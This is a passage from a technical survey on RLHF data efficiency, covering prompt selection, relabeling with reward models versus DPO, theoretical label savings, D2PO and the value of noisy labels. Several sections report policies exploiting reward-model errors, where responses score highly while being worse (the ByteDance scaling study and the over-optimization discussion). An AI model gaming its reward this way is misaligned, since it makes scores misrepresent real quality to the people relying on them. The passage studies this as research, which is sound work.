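| 70B, mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

The overall score fell slightly in all four cases, and the math scores didn't change consistently. Adding the extra prompts without removing any from UltraFeedback didn't help either. Ivison and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback was already diverse enough to teach math and coding. When they repeated the test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the mixed prompts lowered the overall score from 65.8 to 58.9. The drop is so large that it may reflect a failed training run.

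The clear success came from targeting one skill with prompts from the benchmark's own training set. Developers of a general chatbot can rarely match their prompts that closely to what users will ask.

### More prompts and more responses per prompt

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy using reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, and varied the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 16. Most of the improvement came from going from 1 response to 4. The policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before PPO. With the smaller reward model, it averaged 52.3 with 4 responses per prompt and 53.0 with 16; with the larger one, it averaged 53.5 and 53.6. Scores on AlignBench, a test of chat quality, fell markedly at 16 responses.

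They also ran PPO on more than 200,000 prompts and tested the policy during training. The reward model's score rose throughout, but performance on math and coding benchmarks improved quickly at first and then leveled off. In a summarization experiment described below, nearly tripling the prompt data barely helped.

In the 200,000-prompt experiment, the policy trained for longer and moved further from its starting point as it saw more prompts, so the results don't isolate the value of new prompts. Performance could have plateaued because later prompts added little useful training signal, or because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. Comparing many prompts with repeated passes over fewer prompts, using the same amount of training, would help distinguish these explanations.

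Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 math questions, with up to 40 solutions per question. For the same total number of solutions, adding questions worked better than adding solutions to each question, and performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. They therefore recommend training the reward model on as many diverse prompts as possible and the policy on a moderate number of good ones. Their labels recorded whether a solution was correct rather than which response a person preferred, but the result still suggests that a team with 1,000 human comparisons should spread them over many prompts.

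### When a new prompt is worth adding

A simple calculation shows what a new prompt has to offer. Suppose it has one good response and one bad one. The policy picks the good one with probability $p$, and the reward model ranks them correctly with probability $q$. If training makes the policy follow the reward model's ranking, its chance of picking the good response changes from $p$ to $q$, for an average gain of

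$$q - p.$$

If a reward model is right 75% of the time, training on its scores would improve a policy that guesses by 25 points and one that is already right 70% of the time by 5 points. A policy that is right 90% of the time would get worse by 15 points. A policy may do better than this if the reward model's errors are scattered, because they partly cancel out over many prompts.

A new prompt can therefore help only if the reward model ranks the policy's responses to it correctly and the policy doesn't already respond correctly by generalizing from other prompts.

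Reinforcement learning also needs the policy's responses to receive different scores. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) cites earlier proofs that low reward variance makes the training objective nearly flat, so the policy improves slowly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, gives an example from web search. The developers had the model attempt each question eight times and used a language model to check the answers. The model being trained solved 31.4% of the questions on every attempt and 15.5% on none. These questions would have contributed nothing to training, because the algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same question. The developers kept about 2,200 questions that the model solved one to three times out of eight.

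A learned reward model seldom gives two responses exactly the same score. When the policy already handles a prompt well, it may therefore train on small score differences that have little to do with quality, so the prompt can harm training rather than have no effect.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance had a similar problem at a much larger scale. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that adding 5 million prompts to an original 1 million brought no improvement. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer. For most tasks outside math and other reasoning, another reward model had chosen that reference as the best of several earlier samples. The policy's response scored higher than the reference on about 90% of the new prompts. But when the researchers read these responses, they found that many were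 worse than the references and had scored well by exploiting the reward model.

Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, adjusting for differences between subjects, and added them to the original set. This raised the larger policy's overall test score from 34.0 to 35.1. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results. The selection makes sense because a low score suggests that the policy still has something to learn and has not yet found a way to exploit the reward model. But the selection also changed the mix of tasks, so the improvement may not come entirely from avoiding unreliable scores.

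Test scores rose throughout training on tasks with automatic checks, such as running code, but with a learned reward model and no known correct answer, they rose for about 2,100 steps and then declined. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) measured how much accuracy a reward model loses as the policy changes, using three PPO runs and treating a stronger reward model's judgments as correct. The reward model was only 58% to 62% accurate on comparisons that included a response outside the range of its training data, and such responses became more common as training continued.

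Some developers now choose prompts according to how well a reward model can score responses to them. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a separate reward model used only for this purpose. This model estimates how well predicted rankings agree with preference labels, and Apple selected the prompts with the highest estimated agreement among groups of similar prompts.

*Rufus-Air* instead tested several sources of prompts with a public reward model. HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, had more varied tasks, but the reward model had trouble scoring them. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Complex instructions and tasks for AI agents were also unsuitable as prompts, because the reward model couldn't reliably check whether a response met all the requirements.

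The developers filtered HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, down to 75,815 simpler prompts because training on the full set damaged coding and instruction following. To train the policy, they had the reward model score new responses to these prompts and used none of the dataset's human labels. On Arena-Hard v2, an automatic chat benchmark, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

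## Why relabeling with a reward model can beat DPO on the same human data

Policies trained on a reward model's labels often do better than policies trained with DPO directly on the human comparisons, as in the RSO experiments. This is surprising because the reward model learns about human preferences only from those same comparisons, so in principle it has nothing to add. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They favor the explanation that learning to judge responses takes fewer labels than learning to write them, but their results also fit others.

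### More labels but no more information

Let $T$ stand for the annotators' true preferences, $D$ for their comparisons and $L$ for the machine labels. The developer computes $L$ from $D$ without consulting people again, so a basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, applies:

$$I(T;L) \le I(T;D).$$

The mutual information $I(T;D)$ is how much knowing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. Processing the comparisons can lose information about people's preferences, but it can't add any.

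In an earlier example, a reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons produced 80,000 scores. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. If annotators pick the better response 80% of the time, each comparison carries at most 0.28 bits about which response is better. The 1,000 comparisons therefore carry at most about 280 such bits, and the 80,000 scores carry no more than that.

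Sampling new responses doesn't add information about human preferences either, because the policy generates them without new human input. With unlimited computing power, a developer could compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling any responses.

The reward model and the policy also start from a pretrained network, which already contains a lot of information about what people like. This doesn't affect the comparison as long as both start from the same network.

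However, the inequality limits only the information in the labels. A training method may use just part of it, so two methods can get different results from the same labels.

### When the two routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training a reward model first does not change the final policy. They treat a policy as a reward model that scores each response by its log-probability, $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x)$. They assume that the reward models can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policies.

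The first theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, $H(\pi)$, which rewards varied responses. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy then mean minimizing the same loss over the same set of functions, so both give the same result. Call the fitted policy $\hat\pi$, so that the fitted reward is $\log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

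$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big] + H(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi\big].$$

This is largest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training had already found.

A second theorem restores the reference policy and shows that two-stage training matches DPO. It also assumes that the policy class contains the best-fitting policies among all possible policies, both with and without the reference term. Both theorems assume that every training stage finds an exact optimum, but they make no assumption about which responses people compared. Li and colleagues' linear bandit problem with shared features is a simple case of the same equivalence, and DPO and the reward-model methods nearly tied on it.

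With limited data, many policies may fit the comparisons equally well. The theorems show that the two methods have the same set of optimal policies, but a training run ends at only one of them, so the methods could still tend to reach different policies.

### Summaries from the same labels and checkpoint

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* come close to meeting the theorems' assumptions. They train models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Swamy and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 117,000 example summaries. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with offline DPO and another as a reward model, both for one pass through the same comparisons.

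For the reward-model route, the supervised model generated 25 summaries for each prompt in the preference data. The reward model scored them all, producing about 2.3 million scores, or 25 per human label. The researchers kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries for each prompt as a new pair. They then trained the supervised model on these pairs with the same DPO loss, settings and number of steps. They call this online DPO, although they drew all the samples before training began.

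GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The win rates below are averages over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on the human pairs, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| DPO on relabeled samples from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
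| DPO on the human pairs, then on relabeled samples from the resulting policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

DPO on the supervised model's samples, relabeled by the reward model, beat DPO on the human pairs by 6.4 points of win rate for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. With 600 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain both gaps, but differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

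The last row shows another round of training with no new human data. For the smaller model, this round raised the win rate from 49.7% to 59.3%, while a second pass through the human pairs reached only 52.2%. The reward model's labels could therefore still improve a policy that had already trained on the same human comparisons. The larger model also improved, from 54.9% to 59.4%, but it did no better than when it trained on relabeled samples from the start.

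However, the further round also had the advantage of a different reference policy. In both passes over the human pairs, DPO's reference was the supervised model. In the further round, it was the policy that DPO had just produced, so the new policy could move further from the supervised model for the same KL penalty. It is fairer to compare one copy of the supervised model trained on human pairs with another trained on relabeled samples, because both have the same reference policy.

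### More prompts and narrower comparisons

Extra labels might help even if they contain no new information, by making a good policy easier to find. Swamy and colleagues compare this to filling in more squares of a Sudoku puzzle, which makes the puzzle easier without changing its solution. To test the idea, they added prompts from the supervised training set, which nearly tripled the data for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

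New prompts helped much more in the neural bandit problem, but that experiment started with 50 comparisons rather than 93,000. The added Reddit posts were probably too similar to the existing ones to teach the policy much.

Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied training data. The human comparisons include summaries from many models, and many of the best public reward models train on broad mixtures of data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The supervised model wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o judged which was better.

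| Training with GPT-4o's labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO on the labeled pairs | 56.8% |
| DPO on relabeled samples from the supervised model | 58.8% |
| DPO on the labeled pairs, then on relabeled samples from the resulting policy | 65.2% |

The further round still added 8.4 points, so varied comparisons can't be the only explanation. But relabeling the supervised model's samples gained only 2.0 points, compared with 6.4 when the original pairs came from many models. Swamy and colleagues expected a small gain because this step mostly replaces GPT-4o's labels with a reward model's labels on the same kind of summaries.

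The small gain also suggests that much of the improvement in the main experiment came from training on the policy's own summaries instead of other models' summaries. The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable, though, because GPT-4o supplied the labels in one and people in the other.

### Which reward predicts human choices best

A policy can also score responses, so Swamy and colleagues tested whether a separate reward model scores them better. They compared it with DPO's implicit reward and with the scaled log-probability from a policy trained the same way but without a reference policy. The table gives each one's likelihood on held-out human comparisons, which is roughly the probability it assigned to the annotator's choice (guessing would give 0.5).

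| Source of the score | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Policy trained without a reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Part of this difference may come from the scale of the scores. The researchers trained the reward model with ten times the learning rate they used for DPO, and DPO multiplies its log ratios by 0.05. DPO's implicit reward could therefore rank a pair correctly and still assign a probability close to 50%.

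Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it depends only on how the samples are ranked. Swamy and colleagues had each model choose among up to 25 summaries, sampled from either the supervised model or the DPO policy. With enough samples, the separate reward model's picks were the best of any model's, and those of DPO's implicit reward were the worst. Selecting with DPO's implicit reward could still yield better summaries than ordinary sampling from the DPO policy, which is relevant to using DPO models as labelers.

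These results only partly explain the benefit of relabeling. If the separate reward model ranks new summaries more accurately than the DPO policy does, its labels can correct the policy. But both start from the same network and train on the same comparisons, so it still isn't clear why the reward model should generalize better.

### Judging may be easier to learn than generating

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that the rule for judging responses is often simpler than the rule for producing them. Many problems in computer science have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. If human preferences are like this, the comparisons may be enough to learn how to judge responses but not enough to learn directly how to write them.

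A simple reward can require a complicated policy. Suppose, for example, that a response consists of four tokens, each either A or B. A response with two of each gets a reward of 2, and any other response gets 0. A reward model only has to learn to count the A's, but a policy picks one token at a time, so it has to account for how each choice affects the possible endings.

Let the reference policy choose A and B equally often, and set $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then gives each complete response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Suppose the first token is A. If the second is also A, one of the four possible endings is balanced, and the total weight of all four is $e^2 + 3 \approx 10.4$. If the second is B, two of the four endings are balanced, and the total weight of all four is $2e^2 + 2 \approx 16.8$. The optimal policy therefore chooses A as the second token with probability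 $10.4/(10.4+16.8)$, or 38%.

| Tokens so far | Chance that the next token is A |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A | 38% |
| AB | 50% |
| AA | 19% |
| AAB | 12% |
| AAA | 50% |

The last row is 50% because a response that begins with three A's can no longer be balanced. Counting is enough to judge a finished response, but the policy needs a different probability for each situation along the way. The logarithm of each total weight is a Q-function, like the one in Inverse Preference Learning, because it summarizes the rewards of all possible continuations. DPO's loss looks like an ordinary reward model's loss, but DPO has to fit these probabilities directly.

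This doesn't by itself explain the experiments. Traditional theory predicts that a larger set of possible functions takes more data to search, but the policy and the reward model use nearly the same network, so their sets are about the same size. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network could represent either.

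Under these assumptions, a reward model trained on limited data tends to learn a simple reward. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that reward, so two-stage training searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are optimal only for complicated rewards. The researchers prove that two-stage training is equivalent to fitting the comparisons using only the smaller set of policies, provided that the policy can represent the optimal policy for every simple reward.

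Relabeling with a reward model can beat DPO on the same human data without violating the data processing inequality, because the two-stage method also trains the policy using an assumption about what human preferences are like. If that assumption is wrong, it could make the policy worse.

If this explanation is right, the label saving should be above 1 when judging a response is simpler than writing one. The saving should shrink as labels become plentiful enough to determine a good policy directly, and grow for tasks that require long-range planning. The experiments above compare win rates at a fixed number of labels, so we can't tell from them how large the saving is.

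### Tests that make generation easier or judging harder

Swamy and colleagues first tested whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose among up to 25 samples from policies with 1.4 and 6.9 billion. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. Policy size, however, had a clear effect. The smallest network could apparently already judge summaries about as well as the comparisons allowed, while writing them still benefited from a larger one.

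This fits the explanation, but only indirectly. The number of comparisons may have limited all three reward models equally, or the differences may have been too small for GPT-4o to detect with 25 samples.

Another experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o generated the pairs, chose the winners, and wrote the reference summaries. Writing two words takes little planning, so the rule for writing should be about as simple as the rule for judging. The win rate was 21.9% after DPO and 23.2% after a further round with the reward model. That is a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for ordinary summaries with a model of the same size.

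Short summaries may also make less informative training pairs. The researchers sampled at a low temperature, so 25 two-word summaries of the same post may have included many duplicates. The best and worst would then differ very little, and the policy would learn less from them even if the reward model judged the summaries accurately.

In another test, Swamy and colleagues made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. Neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the reference. To judge perfectly, a reward model would need the reference's text, and a policy that had the text could copy it. Judging should therefore be about as complex as writing.

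Relabeling gave no benefit here. The ROUGE-L score was 0.354 after DPO, 0.352 after a further round with the reward model, and 0.358 after a second pass over the original pairs.

The ROUGE-L result is as predicted, but other explanations predict it too. A reward model that can't see the reference may just be inaccurate, and training on inaccurate labels wouldn't help under any explanation. A more decisive experiment would hold the reward model's accuracy fixed and vary only how hard the responses are to write. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against this explanation.

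### Responses missing from the comparisons

Another explanation is that the human comparisons don't cover all the responses a policy might generate. DPO changes the probabilities of responses in the labeled pairs, but it doesn't sample from the policy to check which other responses have become more likely. Two-stage training samples from the policy, and the reward model can give a low score to a bad response that never appeared in the comparisons.

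Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need broader coverage of possible responses than online methods do. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so a method that trains only on fixed pairs can't control it for responses outside those pairs.

If this is the main problem, DPO might not catch up even with more human comparisons of the same kind, so the label saving could be unlimited. If people have already compared the full range of responses the policy might write, relabeling would save few or no labels for this reason.

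Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it fully explains it. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and some offline methods work well with no reference policy at all. Their main experiment also used the same form of regularization for both kinds of pairs. Still, the first-round gain was smaller in the experiment with narrower comparisons, as you would expect if coverage mattered, because those pairs already came from the supervised model.

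In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much coverage can affect the number of labels needed. Their coverage number $C$ compares how much response features vary under the optimal policy and under the starting policy. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B. The optimal policy writes each half the time, while the starting policy writes A 1% of the time. The variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ under the optimal policy and $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$ under the starting policy, so $C$, their ratio, is about 25. Pairs sampled from the starting policy contain one A and one B about a twenty-fifth as often as pairs sampled from the optimal policy.

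For policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on a set of features, online DPO needs a number of labels that grows as

$$C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$$

to get within an error of $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, any method that relies on pairs sampled from the starting policy needs at least on the order of

$$C/\varepsilon^2.$$

Ignoring constant factors, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about 43 times as many labels with fixed pairs as with online training. Each round of online training improves the policy's coverage, so the next round's comparisons are more informative.

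But this saving depends on accurate new preference labels in each round. In Kim and colleagues' theory, an oracle with the true preferences labels the new pairs, while Swamy and colleagues used a reward model trained on the original comparisons. The lower bound for fixed pairs applies to any method of processing them, including training a reward model and relabeling new samples. The result supports collecting human labels in several rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, but it doesn't show that machine labels can replace the later rounds. Kim and colleagues also propose choosing pairs more deliberately to cover the relevant features, which in theory reduces the number of rounds to two.

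### Scores that depend too much on particular words

Razin and colleagues offered another explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They found that DPO's implicit reward relies more on superficial cues from individual tokens than a separate reward model does. The implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of specific tokens. If "The writer wants advice about a job" wins a comparison, DPO may make those words more probable without raising the score of "He is asking whether to quit" by much. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which may be similar for both sentences.

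This would explain why Swamy and colleagues' separate reward model ranked new summaries better even though it started from the same network. Relabeling would then pass the reward model's broader generalization on to the policy. It should save the most human labels when the policy's responses use different wording from the labeled ones.

Razin and colleagues also present evidence against the idea that implicit reward models do worse because generation is harder than judging. This challenges Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an implicit reward model might be able to judge responses on a hard generation task and still need more comparisons than a separate reward model to do it well. Both groups' explanations predict that a separate reward model is the better labeler. An experiment could help distinguish them by having people or a strong model paraphrase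 the labeled responses, which would vary the wording without changing how hard the task is.

### What the theory predicts about label counts

Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods mathematically for rewards that are linear in one set of features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in another. The error of two-stage training depends on the number of reward features, $d_R$, and DPO's error depends on the number of policy features, $d_P$. With $\beta$ adjusted to the number of labels, both errors shrink at the same rate as the labels increase. The implied label saving is therefore roughly

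$$\frac{d_P}{d_R}.$$

If the policy has three times as many features as the reward, DPO would need about three times as many labels as training a reward model. This advantage disappears if the policy and the reward have the same number of features. Nika and colleagues expect a larger difference in problems with many steps, where a good policy can be much more complicated than the reward.

For language models, counting parameters gives a ratio close to 1, since the policy and the reward model are usually similar networks. The result would predict a large saving only if the reward is still effectively simpler than the policy, which Swamy and colleagues assume.

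If the reward model can't represent the true reward, two-stage training has a constant error that more labels can't remove. Adjusting $\beta$ can limit the effect of the mismatch in DPO, so with enough labels, the saving could fall below 1.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine this question with unlimited preference data, so that only the models' ability to represent the right functions matters:

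| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimal policy | Equal results | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either may be better |

If only the reward model is powerful enough, DPO can do worse than two-stage training even with unlimited data, so the gap can't be measured as a number of labels saved. Online DPO doesn't always close the gap. If only the policy is powerful enough, two-stage training can do worse than DPO, again even with unlimited data. These cases matter because developers sometimes use reward models and policies of very different sizes. Shi and colleagues mention an OpenAI system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

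They then construct a task in which both models can represent the right answer but labels are limited. The true reward depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features. A reward model can take advantage of this sparsity, but in their example DPO's way of expressing the reward distorts it. With $n$ labels, DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$. The reward model's error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{k\ln d}{n},$$

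ignoring smaller factors, if training limits the number of features it can use.

Suppose 10 features matter out of 10,000. Since $10 \times \ln 10{,}000$ is about 92, the label saving is roughly $10{,}000/92$, or 109. That is an impressive figure, but finding the best small set of features can require an impractical search. A more practical method penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, and Shi and colleagues' error bound for it is $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, DPO then needs about

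$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{k\ln d}$$

times as many labels. In the same example, the saving is about 11 for an error of 0.1 and about 1 for an error of 0.01. These calculations leave out constant factors, so they show how the saving depends on the task rather than what a developer should expect.

Language model developers don't usually limit their reward models to a few features in this way. But the sparse example shows that two-stage training can need fewer labels without any extra information about people's preferences, as long as the reward has a simple structure and the training method favors such rewards.

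### Reward models with outside knowledge

A reward model that starts from a stronger pretrained network than the policy can add information about human preferences that is in neither the comparisons nor the policy's own network. The stronger network has learned from other text, which may include corrections, reviews, arguments and examples of good writing. The data processing inequality still holds, because the reward model's labels draw on this pretraining as well as the human comparisons.

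Such a reward model can save many labels even if judging is no easier than generating. The saving depends on what the stronger network already encodes about the task, so we can't attribute all of the gain to relabeling when an experiment uses a much larger reward model. In the RSO experiments, the advantage over DPO on the human pairs mostly disappeared for summaries when the policy was as large as the ranking model. It barely changed for dialogue, so outside knowledge was probably less important there.

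A larger reward model doesn't always add useful knowledge. In the Pythia experiments, increasing the reward model from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters did not noticeably improve its choice of summaries, but Ivison and colleagues' grade-school math prompts worked well only with the larger of two UltraFeedback reward models. Judging a summary of a Reddit post may require little that the smaller Pythia model doesn't know, while judging a math solution often requires following the calculation.

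## D2PO: a fixed budget of preference labels extended with machine labels

In the summarization experiments above, Swamy and colleagues did not update the reward model as the policy changed. Meta kept its reward models up to date, but it had over a million human comparisons. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) tried regular updates on a budget of a few thousand labels. The method collects these labels in small batches throughout training, and between batches a reward model labels many more pairs.

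The experiments used no human annotators. Their gold labels, meaning the labels treated as the truth, came from a known formula, GPT-4 or another reward model.

### The algorithm

D2PO is short for discriminator-guided DPO. The discriminator is a model that judges responses, by default an ordinary reward model. The reward model and the policy both start by training on the same 1,600 gold-labeled pairs, the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and the policy with DPO. The main loop then works as follows:

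1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and the higher-scoring response becomes the winner.
3. The policy trains on this pair with the DPO loss, and the algorithm adds the pair to a pool.
4. After a set number of pairs, the algorithm picks a few from the pool and collects gold labels for them. It normally picks the pairs with the closest scores, because the reward model is least certain about those.
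5. The reward model trains on the new gold labels, and so does the policy. The algorithm then empties the pool and starts again.

Unlike in SURF, the reward model never trains on its own labels, so its mistakes don't feed back into its training. Picking pairs at random in step 4 generally worked about as well as picking the pairs with the closest scores.

Singhal and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic tasks, each with a formula for the true reward:

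- **Unique Nouns** counts the different nouns in a response of 50 tokens.
- **Word Collector** counts how many of 30 common words appear in a response of 50 words.
- **Contrastive Distillation** takes a text's log-probability under a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and subtracts its log-probability under one with 125 million.
- **Math** asks for a step-by-step solution to a nested arithmetic expression and subtracts a point for every edit needed to correct the steps, so a perfect solution scores 0.

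| Task | Gold labels at the start | Gold labels during training | Machine labels | Machine labels per gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | 1,600 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 6 |
| Word Collector | 1,600 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 11 |
| Contrastive Distillation | 1,600 | 2,000 | 64,000 | 18 |
| Math | 1,600 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 9 |

The policies had only 1.3 billion parameters for Math and 125 million for the other tasks. The rewards also have little to do with what people like. One response that scored 40 on Unique Nouns was just a string of nouns. These tasks can show how quickly a policy learns a given reward, but human preferences may be harder to learn.

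### Collecting all the gold labels at the start

Before testing D2PO, Singhal and colleagues compared three methods that use a fixed set of 50,000 gold labels. Offline DPO trained on the labeled pairs. The other two trained a reward model on the same pairs, used it to score new samples from the policy, and updated the policy with either PPO or the DPO loss. The table gives the final true reward, and higher is better.

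| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with the reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on machine-labeled samples | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

DPO on machine-labeled samples performed best on all four tasks. PPO used the same kind of reward model but did worse than offline DPO on two of them, so the training method mattered as well as the labels.

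The source of the original pairs may explain part of the gain. For Unique Nouns and Word Collector, the pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses written by other models. For Contrastive Distillation, they came from the same 125-million-parameter model that the policy started from, but the machine labels still helped. Even there, the fixed pairs matched the policy's responses less closely as the policy changed.

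### Collecting gold labels during training

Fresh gold labels helped far more than old ones. With 50,000 gold labels from the start, the best of the three methods scored 7.8 on Word Collector. Without machine labels, DPO scored 16.2 with 5,600 gold labels, 4,000 of which were for its own latest responses.

This gold-only method is the right baseline for judging what the machine labels add. It trains on far fewer pairs than D2PO, so Singhal and colleagues tried to compensate by making repeated passes over each new batch of Word Collector labels.

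| Passes over each batch | Training pairs, counting repeats | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 64,000 | 2.1 |

Training with sixteen passes failed, even though it gave the policy about as much training as D2PO's 64,000 machine labels. Mixing in older gold-labeled pairs didn't help. Much of the value of the reward model's labels seems to be that they let the policy train for that long on new pairs instead of repeats.

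With the same gold budget, D2PO reached a higher reward than the gold-only method on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation. On Unique Nouns, it reached the top reward sooner. On Math, it showed no clear advantage.

Singhal and colleagues also report that on Word Collector, D2PO reached a reward of about 35 after 100 gold labels, while the gold-only method needed 300. That would be a threefold reduction in gold labels, but the figure has two problems. A reward of 35 exceeds Word Collector's stated maximum of 30, so the numbers may belong to Unique Nouns, where scores above 30 do occur. The counts also leave out the 1,600 gold labels that both methods started with. Including them makes the totals 1,700 and 1,900, a reduction by a factor of only 1.1. The researchers say the starting labels did not affect how the methods compared, so the threefold reduction might hold without them, but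 the published comparison doesn't test this.

They also ran a more realistic chat test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one version, GPT-4 supplied 500 gold labels during training, at 12 cents each, or $60 per run. In the other, a public reward model called Eurus supplied 3,000. D2PO reached a higher gold reward than the alternatives within these budgets. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates ranged from 6.3% to 10.4% with no consistent pattern, so the higher gold reward didn't reliably make the policy better at chat. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the gold sources and the benchmark favor different things.

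### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

To find out why fresh labels mattered so much, the researchers measured how often the fixed reward model picked the same winner as the gold formula on pairs sampled from the policy at different points in training. Although the reward model had been trained on 50,000 gold labels, its accuracy fell on most tasks, especially Word Collector and Math. At times it was close to 50%, about the same as random guessing.

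As the policy trains, what the reward model has learned tends to become less useful for comparing responses. Suppose the reward model for Word Collector has learned that responses containing "provide" and "information" tend to score well. Early in training, some responses contain these words and others don't, so the rule often picks the right winner. Once the policy learns to put both words in every response, the rule can't distinguish between responses, and the reward model has to rely on cues it learned less well. The policy also moves toward responses that the reward model overrates, which is the same process that produces overoptimization.

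New gold labels help because they compare the current policy's responses, so they teach the reward model about differences that still exist. D2PO's reward model stayed better than chance throughout training, and its accuracy sometimes rose, although it had far fewer gold labels than the fixed reward model. With Eurus as the gold source, updating the reward model also helped early in training, but less.

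This makes it risky to plan around a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. The fixed reward model looked useful at the start but was nearly worthless later, and its scores would not have revealed the change. A small batch of new labels on the policy's latest responses is enough for a rough check, since with 100 labels the standard error of the measured accuracy is about five percentage points.

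### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose each machine label is right with probability $a$, and that its errors are independent of each other and of the responses. The proofs in *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) use the fact that flipping a label with probability $\rho$ has the same effect as replacing it with a coin toss with probability $2\rho$, because half of all coin tosses give the right label anyway. Labels that are 75% accurate are therefore like a set in which half the labels are correct and the other half are coin tosses, with no way to tell which are which.

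You might expect 64,000 of these labels to be worth 32,000 clean ones, but the coin tosses also add noise. To see how much, count a label as $+1$ if a response with some trait wins and $-1$ if it loses. If clean labels would average $m$, the noisy ones average $(2a-1)m$. When the choice is close, the random error in an average of $n$ labels is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ either way. The ratio of signal to error is then

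$$(2a-1)\,m\sqrt{n} = m\sqrt{(2a-1)^2\,n},$$

which is what $(2a-1)^2\,n$ clean labels would give. At 75% accuracy the factor is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so 64,000 labels are worth at most about 16,000.

| Accuracy | Value of one label, in clean labels | Value of 64,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 640 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 2,560 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 16,000 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 40,960 |

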